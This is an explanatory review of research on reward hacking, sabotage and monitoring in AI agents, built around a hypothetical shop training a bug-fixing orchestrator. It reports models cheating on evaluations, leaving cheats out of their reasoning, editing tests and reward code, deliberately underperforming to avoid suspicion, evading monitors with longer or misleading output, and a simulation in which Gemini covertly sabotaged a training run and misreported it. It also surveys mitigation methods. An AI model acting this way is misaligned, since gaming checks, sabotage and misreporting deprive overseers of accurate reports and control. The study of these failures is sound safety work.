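The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to monitor its cybersecurity tests for cheating. In these tests, an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the cheating rate over 475 runs per model was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude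 Opus 4.7. AISI checked the monitor against examples found by hand, and considers the rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

One of these tests was accidentally impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for review. The models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of hacks came with an explicit justification, so a reviewer who searched only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

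Reports of finished work can also mislead a reviewer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in some tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the model described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code. These runs were marked as cheating, but the marks looked at first like mistakes by the grader. A reviewer should therefore compare an orchestrator's summary with the patch the worker actually wrote.

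### What counts as hacking

All these methods require the tester to know what the task allows, which is sometimes unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. According to the instructions, the test measured "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. Astra could reach the chess engine Stockfish from its environment. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned it in its final answer.

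Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count those tools as part of its ability. After Hoang added a file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model did not use an engine in any of five games. To find the shortest change that worked, Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions three times each, then tested the best five in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten. None of the new versions mentioned engines. Hoang concluded that testers should distinguish between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking a stated one.

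In a reply, Brendan Long pointed out that an experimenter can try every wording and see which one works, while someone using the system for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they intended. A developer who trains an orchestrator is in the same position as that user. For example, nobody at the shop would think to include the instruction "do not return 5 March for every order".

Both points hold. Reward hacking, as defined here, depends on whether behaviour serves the intended task, so playing Stockfish's moves in a test of the model's own chess is a hack even if the model misunderstood. Its understanding does matter for judging its motive, and Hoang's result weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke a rule. But unclear wording can't explain every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened planted files in 16.3% of runs after being explicitly told not to read the folder.

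The chess rates also vary a good deal with the set-up. In a small pilot, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, Astra used the engine in three of ten games with the ordinary instructions and in none of ten after a short agreement about honesty that didn't mention engines. A difference that small could easily be chance. The baseline of three in ten is more informative, because the original experiment found engine use in 18 of 20 runs. A tester can deal with some of this uncertainty by running each test once with the ordinary instructions, to measure how often the system does something unintended, and once with the rule spelled out, to measure how often it does so against a clear instruction.

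### What published rates say about a new orchestrator

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data.

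*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, gives rates at the high end of the range, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied at 4.1%, but the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank are weak evidence of a real difference. The test also covers behavior other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

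These rates can help a developer choose workers or a starting model, but they are much less useful for predicting how an orchestrator will behave after further training. The OLMo-3 run looked normal for its first 250 steps, so a low rate at the start, or even halfway through, would have been falsely reassuring. The tracker's scenarios also can't include the gap in the shop's test suite, which the orchestrator would learn to exploit when trained on the shop's reward.

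Rates for single agents may not carry over to a team either, since agents often copy a teammate's accepted cheat, as Vaid found.

A low rate may also mean that the model recognised the test. In peralice's experiments, telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating on one artificial task from 34% to 7% of runs. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs instead of 57%. These are quick results, and peralice calls them very tentative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses evaluation awareness as an issue for fixed tests, and describes monitoring during training and deployment as another source of evidence.

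The shop therefore needs to take its own measurements, on its own kind of bug and with the orchestrator and workers running together. At several points in training, it could audit a random sample of accepted patches and add a few impossible bugs and planted answer files. When a worker opens a planted file, the shop can tell from the log which worker it was, and may be able to tell from the orchestrator's plan whether an instruction sent it there. The shop should plant these files only in runs that earn no reward, because rewarding an orchestrator when its workers pass by copying the answers would teach it to send them looking for more.

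## When reward hacking becomes sabotage

From planted files and audits, the shop can learn how often its agents cheat, but a single rate covers very different acts. A worker that writes 5 March into a patch and a worker that deletes the 29 February test both get a wrong patch accepted. The hard-coded date leaves the test suite as it was, while the deletion takes away part of the shop's ability to notice the error. Three questions help a reviewer tell such acts apart:

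1. What did the agent change: the result, the record of the reward, or the check?
2. Does the effect outlast the episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward?
3. Did the change serve the score, or did it serve to weaken oversight?

This definition of an episode comes from *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research on the motives that training might produce. For an orchestrator, an episode is one whole attempt. Logs and file comparisons usually show what changed and for how long, but rarely why.

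### Four acts in the shop

Hard-coding 5 March changes only the result. If the shop ships the patch, some customers will get wrong dates instead of an error, but the same tests will check the next attempt.

Suppose instead that a worker deletes the 29 February test from the copy of the project that the grader is about to run. This weakens the check for this attempt, but other attempts are unaffected if each starts from a fresh copy.

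A worker with write access to the shop's shared test suite could go further and edit the function that compares dates so that any date within a week of the right one passes. The tests for the delivery bug then pass, and wrong patches for other bugs will pass next month too.

Finally, an agent can damage a check when no reward is at stake. After training, the shop asks the orchestrator to tidy the test suite, and nothing scores the work. A worker removes the leap-year tests and reports that it removed only duplicates.

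| Act | What changed | Outlasts the episode? | What it served | Sabotage by effect? | Sabotage by purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding 5 March | Result | Only if the shop ships the patch | Score | Not of the check | No |
| Deleting a test from a private copy | Check | No | Probably the score | Yes, briefly | Not if the agent only wanted the score |
| Loosening the shared suite | Check | Yes | Score, weaker oversight or both | Yes | Unclear from the act alone |
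| Removing tests when nothing is scored | Check | Yes | Not the score | Yes | Possibly, but it could be a mistake |

An agent can also leave the patch and the tests alone and write "passed" into the file from which the training program reads the verdict. For that episode, this works as well as deleting every test. The damage lasts longer if someone later uses the false verdict to choose training data.

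### Effect and purpose

Sabotage in the broad sense is defined by damage alone, so a reviewer doesn't need to know what the agent wanted. The reviewer compares the check before and after the change, restores the original, and rescores every result that the damaged version graded. The drawback is that this definition also covers honest accidents, such as an engineer merging a bad test.

Sabotage in the strict sense requires damage to be the purpose. This matters when deciding whether to trust the policy on other tasks. If the orchestrator loosened the test suite because that raised its reward, removing the incentive will probably help, but if its goal was to weaken oversight, it may try again on work that nobody scores.

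To investigate the workers' purpose, the shop could give them the same access on a task where the shared suite doesn't affect the reward, and see whether they still loosen it. Loosening it once wouldn't prove intent, because a habit learned in training can also appear where it earns nothing. A pattern across different tasks would be much harder to explain as habit.

Concealment is weaker evidence than it seems that a model has a goal beyond its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model whose only goal is a high score has reason to do this whenever it would lose that score if caught.

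An orchestrator can also intend sabotage that a worker carries out. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the founder of a failing startup told GPT-5.5 that a line in a list of assets was outdated. The line recorded a $35,000 transfer to the founder, and GPT-5.5 removed it. A worker told to "remove the outdated February test" might comply in the same way, with no aim of its own. A reviewer therefore has to read the orchestrator's instruction as well as the worker's log.

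Reviewers can probably recognise a policy that sabotages openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models that had learned to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and on two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The sample was small, and the test did not show how well the audit would detect a model that hides its sabotage.

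### What the update reinforces

Ordinary GRPO training can lead a policy to tamper with the check that scores it, but it reinforces lasting damage much less directly. Suppose the orchestrator makes eight attempts at a bug that no worker can fix, so every honest attempt scores 0.

- If one attempt deletes the test from its private copy and passes, its advantage is +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38.
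- If one attempt loosens the shared suite after four others have failed, it passes and so do the three that the grader scores afterwards. All four get +1, although three of them did nothing to deserve it.
- If the suite was already loose when the group began, all eight pass and every advantage is zero.

This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It suggests that the update most strongly rewards tampering that helps only one attempt. An attempt that loosens the test suite gets no credit for any effect this has on attempts made a month later.

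However, the policy may not distinguish between editing a private copy of the tests and editing the shared original. If training has reinforced "edit the test file until the patch passes", a worker that is given write access to the shared file could do lasting damage through the same habit, without any new motive. This is another reason to deny workers write access to the shared test suite.

Single models do learn to exploit such openings. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models with reinforcement learning in four kinds of environment, each with a different loophole, one of which allowed reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

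In 2024, Anthropic published an experiment by Denison and colleagues that tested whether small hacks lead to larger ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task it could flatter a user's political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never had during training. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in seven. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. The experiment showed that gaming can generalise to tampering, though it did so in about one trial in 700, and after a curriculum designed to encourage it.

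### From a trick to a strategy

Removing tests when nothing is scored earns no reward, so direct reinforcement can't explain it. Something learned in training would have to generalise.

Much reward hacking may need no thought about rewards, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests by rote, as it might any other coding habit. Reward-seeking is a broader concept, which Højmark and colleagues define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they stress that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other, because a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

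Current models seem to fall somewhere in between. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists examples of misbehaviour such as hard-coding test cases and playing down problems. It describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a general drive to score well.

Training on varied tasks could favour the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose each update that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds, relative to honest work, by 1.01, and a run contains 1,000 such updates. With one kind of task, the odds of the trick and the general strategy can both grow about 21,000-fold, so if the general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer, it stays that way. If the same updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, the odds of each trick grow only 2.7-fold. The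 general strategy still gains from every update and ends up about eight times as common as the trick for any given task. The example assumes that the general strategy works equally well on every kind of task, which favours it.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to base such arguments on measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups.

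An orchestrator trained on thousands of different bugs, all graded by passing tests, could plausibly become reward-seeking, though this is an inference from toy models. The likelihood depends on how much the successful tricks vary from bug to bug. If hard-coding the expected value works on every bug, the orchestrator has little need to think about the grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

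Reward-seeking is difficult to observe directly. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to do the task and one that aims to satisfy the grader behave the same way. Reading a model's written reasoning only sometimes helps to distinguish them, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed to match.

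They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. For each belief, they used about 4,600 documents that described what a grader or some other party preferred. The documents never showed a model acting on that preference, so the trained model had no behaviour to imitate. Putting the claim in the prompt would have been simpler but less reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tried a prompt in which the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

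A single belief turned out to be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, it may start using them to please the grader. It may also infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite worlds. In one, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops, and in the other the preferences were swapped. The measure is

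grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when only the grader wants them) − (rate when only the users want them)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The average across tasks uses the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training. The parties described in the documents were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law on coding style. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between those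 three changed comparatively little.

In the more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
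| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds, calculated from these rounded figures, rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. In one of the transcripts the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise, and broke it.

The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it received any documents, so the belief that completion is rewarded did not make the model much more dishonest than it already was. The opposite belief had a much larger effect, making the model keep its promise. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern,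 with a small gap between the two sets of documents at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

### How far to trust the measure

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had each trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but a positive gap on a single model still deserves some caution. A gap that grows during training is better evidence, because a constant bias in the documents wouldn't produce it.

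The method also measured larger gaps in two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to reward hack. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. So training a model to cheat on tests can make it more responsive to graders even on matters as trivial as coding style, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

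Other explanations for the o3 trend remain possible. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. Højmark and colleagues examined both explanations and found that neither accounted for the change. The stable gaps between other parties are weaker evidence against these explanations than they seem, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. The trend was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise task but mixed on two other evaluations. All the checkpoints also come from a single run without safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

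In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the same method in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. This was a project for a training course, and the o3 run may have been much longer or more varied. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any amount of RLVR produces reward-seeking.

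### Motives that earn the same reward

Reward-seeking is one of several motives that would score well in training. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seekers" for the wider family of models that pursue success in training, or something closely tied to it. One kind seeks reward on the current episode. Another seeks reinforcement of each action, which is equivalent when the only reward arrives at the end of the episode. An influence-seeker seeks to keep shaping the model's later behaviour, and would give up reward now to do so. Redwood Research distinguishes all of these from schemers, which seek influence as a means to some further goal.

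Models with different motives should behave differently in the shop. The table is inferred from Redwood Research's idealised descriptions, and real models will probably have a mixture of these motives.

| What drives the policy | Deletes a private test to pass | Loosens the suite when only later episodes benefit | Damages a check when nothing is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow habit | If the task resembles training | Only by accident | Only if the habit misfires |
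| Reward on this episode | Yes, if it expects to succeed | No reason to | Only if it believes something is scoring it |
| Influence on later behaviour | If that helps it survive training | If that helps it survive training | If that helps it survive training |
| A further goal | If that serves the goal | If that serves the goal | If that serves the goal |

All of these policies could have the same reward curve, so a reviewer can't tell them apart from that curve alone. The most informative evidence a reviewer can find is lasting damage that earns no reward in the current episode, because neither rote hacking nor simple reward-seeking explains it well.

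Redwood Research expects developers to notice a simple reward-seeker fairly early. In one proposed experiment, an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training process inside an isolated container. A model that wants only immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motive. But the model may not believe the offer, and an influence-seeker would have good reason to decline. Redwood Research also warns that training against the visible signs could leave less visible motives in place.

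A policy can have more than one motive. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models by the computations that influence their actions, which can gain or lose influence during training. An orchestrator could have both a rote habit of hard-coding dates and some reasoning about graders, and training would strengthen both if both got patches accepted.

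### Sabotage with no reward to gain

Lynch and colleagues describe a clear case of sabotage motivated by something other than reward. In their simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team planned a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini's record showed that it had objected because it believed the model would lose the ability to withdraw consent. The project lead overruled the objection and restricted where Gemini could post.

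Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It then found that the training program would load a file from a local cache without comparing it with the approved version. Gemini put a file there with the right shape but filled with zeros. The run finished normally, removed nothing, and overwrote the production checkpoint. In its summary, Gemini reported success and left out the substitution. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

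Judged by the three questions, Gemini's actions were sabotage in both senses. Gemini changed an input to the work and then the report on it, the effect outlasted the task, and the purpose was to stop the experiment, with no score involved.

In 20 runs of the scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work covertly 11 times and intervened openly another eight. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change, and ten other models made none in 200 runs. But open intervention was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

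These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, but it sabotaged the work about as often in those runs (seven of 12) as in the others (four of eight). The study doesn't link the sabotage to reward hacking in training, but it does show that a model can have a reason to undermine a project that its training score would never reveal. An orchestrator could hold such an objection through an entire run of bug fixing, because no bug would prompt it to act on the objection and the verifier would therefore never penalize it.

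### Visible graders and imagined ones

One view is that misbehaviour learned from a verifier's rewards doesn't spread to tasks without a verifier. GRPO gives no credit for effects beyond the episode, many hacks are narrow habits, and the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The failed replication on Olmo 3 is also consistent with this view. If this view is right, an orchestrator that cheats on tests should be fairly safe on work without tests.

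The opposing view is that learning to cheat changes a model more generally. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, reports Anthropic's finding that a model that learned to hack its coding tasks began to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging research. Denison and colleagues' 45 trials provide weaker evidence for this view.

The o3 results support only a weaker form of the first view. The promise task did not tell the model what the grader wanted. The model filled this in from memory and acted on it, even though it remembered that the developer wanted something else. Its behaviour therefore depended on its belief in a grader, which need not exist. Redwood Research likewise considers it plausible that a reward-seeker in ordinary use would act as though it were still in training. If the shop removes the tests from a task, the orchestrator may still guess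 how someone will score it.

No published study seems to have measured reward-seeking or sabotage in an orchestrator trained on a verifier's verdicts, so it is unknown how often this turns into deliberate damage to a verifier. Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by instilling the opposing beliefs in the orchestrator alone, keeping its workers frozen, and comparing the instructions it writes under each. Adding an unscored task, like the test-suite tidying, would show whether any difference persists when the orchestrator has no reward to gain.

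## Changing the training run to reduce hacking

A developer who can't close every gap in the verifier can still change what the policy learns from suspicious attempts. Some methods need a detector, usually called a monitor, that reads each attempt and flags likely hacks. Others, such as projected audit correction, need a second source of judgement, and a few need neither. None of the studies below trained an orchestrator with frozen workers.

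| Method | What it needs | How it treats a hack | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A monitor | Lowers the reward of flagged attempts | The policy learns hacks that the monitor misses |
| Screening | A monitor | Leaves flagged attempts out of the update | A few missed hacks can dominate what remains |
| GRAFT | A monitor | Stores what the policy learns from flagged attempts in parameters that the developer later removes | Hacks unlike the flagged ones can survive |
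| Debate | A critic and a judge | Gives the judge arguments against the answer | The critic learns to mislead the judge |
| MCVL | Examples free of hacks | Rejects experience that seems to make the policy worse | The method's own estimate may favour the hack |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that permits the hack | Rewards it as obedience to an instruction | Results vary widely between runs |
| Gradient regularisation | A modified update | Steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward | A hack that works broadly may survive |

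### Penalising or screening out flagged attempts

Suppose a monitor flags the patch with the hard-coded date in the earlier group of eight attempts but misses the one with the 29-day February. With a penalty equal to the reward, the flagged patch scores 0 and its advantage falls from +1 to −0.77, so training discourages it. Screening removes the flagged patch from the group, so it has no effect on the update. The missed patch's advantage rises in both cases, to +1.29 with the penalty and +1.15 with screening, because the flagged patch no longer raises the average.

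*Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, compared these methods on Qwen3-4B. The model trained on programming problems with GRPO for 200 steps. Each prompt mentioned that a run_tests() function would evaluate the solution, and the model could earn the full reward by writing its own version of that function. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of attempts. Without intervention, the model found the loophole in every run within about 80–100 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time on new problems.

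With a monitor that was always right, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which the researchers couldn't explain. Some hacking remained under screening because a correct solution can also overwrite the tests. Such solutions kept their reward, so overwriting became more common.

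Real monitors make mistakes, so the researchers also tried three imperfect kinds: the perfect monitor with some verdicts flipped at random, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Penalties prevented more hacking than screening did, but at the same monitor accuracy they lowered coding performance by about 2 percentage points more. The judge was right only about half the time during training, yet it caught 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave protection, but screening failed in two of three runs. With either method, the model learned noticeably less about programming because the judge also flagged many honest solutions.

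A penalty can be too small even when the monitor is good. A correct solution earned 3 points, and almost any readable answer earned another 0.5. The penalty was 3, so a caught hack scored 0.5 and a missed one 3.5. With 90% of hacks caught, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure scored only 0.5, so hacking still scored higher, and in one run it became the dominant strategy. For a hack to score lower than an honest failure on average, the penalty has to exceed the reward for passing divided by the share of hacks caught. That is 3.3 points if the monitor catches 90% of hacks and 6 points if it catches half, but no penalty is large enough for a hack it never catches. If the monitor also flags 10% of correct solutions, a penalty of 6 lowers their average reward by 0.6 points.

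Screening has a different weakness, which is that missed hacks make up a larger share of the update as the monitor flags and removes more attempts. In one run with the Haiku judge, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was wrong more often than right. The judge ended up screening out nearly every answer, and almost all of the remaining ones were hacks.

The longer answers may have been a way of evading the judge. In a run that hacked past the probe, the later programs contained more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. Across the runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. These observations come from a few runs and don't prove that evasion caused the fall.

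Each setting had only three runs, and most runs either had almost no hacking or reached hacking rates of 40–60%. Under the penalty, the randomly wrong monitor with 90% accuracy gave an average hacking rate of 15%, with hacking in one of three runs. The probe, with 80% accuracy, gave 0%. A difference of one run in three could easily be luck, so a developer shouldn't choose a probe on this evidence alone, or conclude from a single clean run that a method works.

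### Storing hacks in parameters that can be removed

Penalties reward evasion, because a hack that the monitor misses keeps its full reward. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) leaves the reward alone and changes which parameters learn from a flagged attempt. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, describe a procedure that works as follows:

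1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they add about 0.7% in total.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both adapters on, and score the attempts as usual.
3. Have the monitor read each attempt.
4. Update both adapters from unflagged attempts. Update only the forget adapter from flagged ones, at double strength.
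5. Meanwhile, train the retain adapter by itself on a few "anchor" tasks, ideally ones without a loophole, so that the model also works with the forget adapter off.
6. After training, remove the forget adapter.

Doubling the update keeps the overall push towards a flagged hack about the same as without a monitor. If the update weren't doubled, the monitor would act as a hidden penalty, and training would again favor evading it.

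GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the group average. In the delivery-bug group, the correct patches and the patch that missed the 29-day February would each get an advantage of +1.14, and the rejected patches would each get −0.86. The patch with the hard-coded date would also get +1.14, but it would update only the forget adapter.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles. The model had to reach a target by using each given number once. It returned a solution and a test file, and earned the reward if the solution passed that test. The monitor caught the model only when it replaced the test with one that always passes. It missed cases where the model deleted the rule about using each number once or swapped in an easier puzzle.

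| Training | Attempts that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the trick that the monitor could catch, but the model learned to delete the rule instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the run was free of hacking. The GRAFT model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version without loopholes.

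The undetectable tricks never became common under GRAFT, probably because the detectable one already earned the full reward, so the policy had little to gain by finding another. This protection depends on which trick the policy discovers first. In one of six toy tasks with a much smaller model, the policy could earn extra reward by adding words such as "indeed" or "actually" to its sums. When Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor could detect with those it missed, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time.

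The other toy results were more favourable to GRAFT. It led to less hacking than penalties did, even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable hacks, though the model often did worse at the task. The anchor training for these tasks included a penalty for flagged attempts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate GRAFT's effect from that of penalties.

In a larger test, Ward and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-32B on records of agents doing command-line tasks. Half the records contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to hack, it did so on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered records. Without that prompt, models trained with nearly every method hacked on less than about 5% of tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence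 about ordinary use. Each method had only one training run.

GRAFT can fail in three ways. If the policy hacks on every attempt, the retain adapter has no honest successes to learn from, and a penalty may work better. The forget adapter can also absorb useful skills, which disappear when the developer removes it. Finally, a missed hack can stay in the retain adapter if it has little in common with the flagged ones. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, notes that the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning tasks also took a single turn, unlike a run with dozens of workers.

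For developers who have no labelled hacks, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that prepares one adapter with artificial examples of hacking. It suppressed about 63% of hacking, less than versions that use labels.

GRAFT could avoid penalizing an orchestrator's sensible instructions when a worker hacks, though the experiments didn't test this. Suppose the orchestrator writes "find out why 29 February fails", and a worker hard-codes the date anyway. A penalty would discourage the instruction, while GRAFT would only keep that attempt out of the retain adapter. But the policy still hacks during training, in up to 38% of attempts in the arithmetic experiment, so the developer needs an isolated grader at least as much as in an ordinary run.

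### Training with a critic

In debate training, one model proposes an answer and a critic argues against it, which gives the judge a second assessment to use when deciding whether the answer is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdict is the reward.

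The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acted as both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which wasn't trained during the run and voted eight times on each answer. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

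| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Exact answer checker | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer checker. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. By 30% of the way through the judge-only run, about 90% of the solver's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The solver trained with a critic didn't start doing this.

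Debate needed more training steps, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. It also created a new kind of hacking. In early experiments, the critic swayed the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50–150 words. Even then, the critic used bold text and nitpicked the wording of problems, and it invented quotations when the judge was weakened.

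In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable if the solver improves, because only the solver's first answer matters in deployment. This is reasonable as long as developers discard the critic. They acknowledge that a word limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and that debate can't help if the two sides collude.

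Guan and Hou (2026) had much less success with a different form of debate in *When Debate Fails*, a study from an AAAI symposium. They trained one model, the prover, to break a claim about a long text into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, gave each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then chose one to pursue, ideally the one with the least accurate estimate, and the process repeated until a stronger language model could check the last claim. In theory, a dishonest prover should lose to a well-calibrated estimator.

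In practice, neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Smaller claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement over the original 1-billion-parameter model. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but say their results don't refute the theory. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment is better evidence that this form of debate is hard to train than that it rewards falsehood.

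Both studies concern judged rewards. When the reward comes from a test suite instead, a critic's arguments can't cause a patch to be rejected. Kenton and colleagues' answer checker also outperformed both judged rewards, which is a reason to keep an exact check where one exists.

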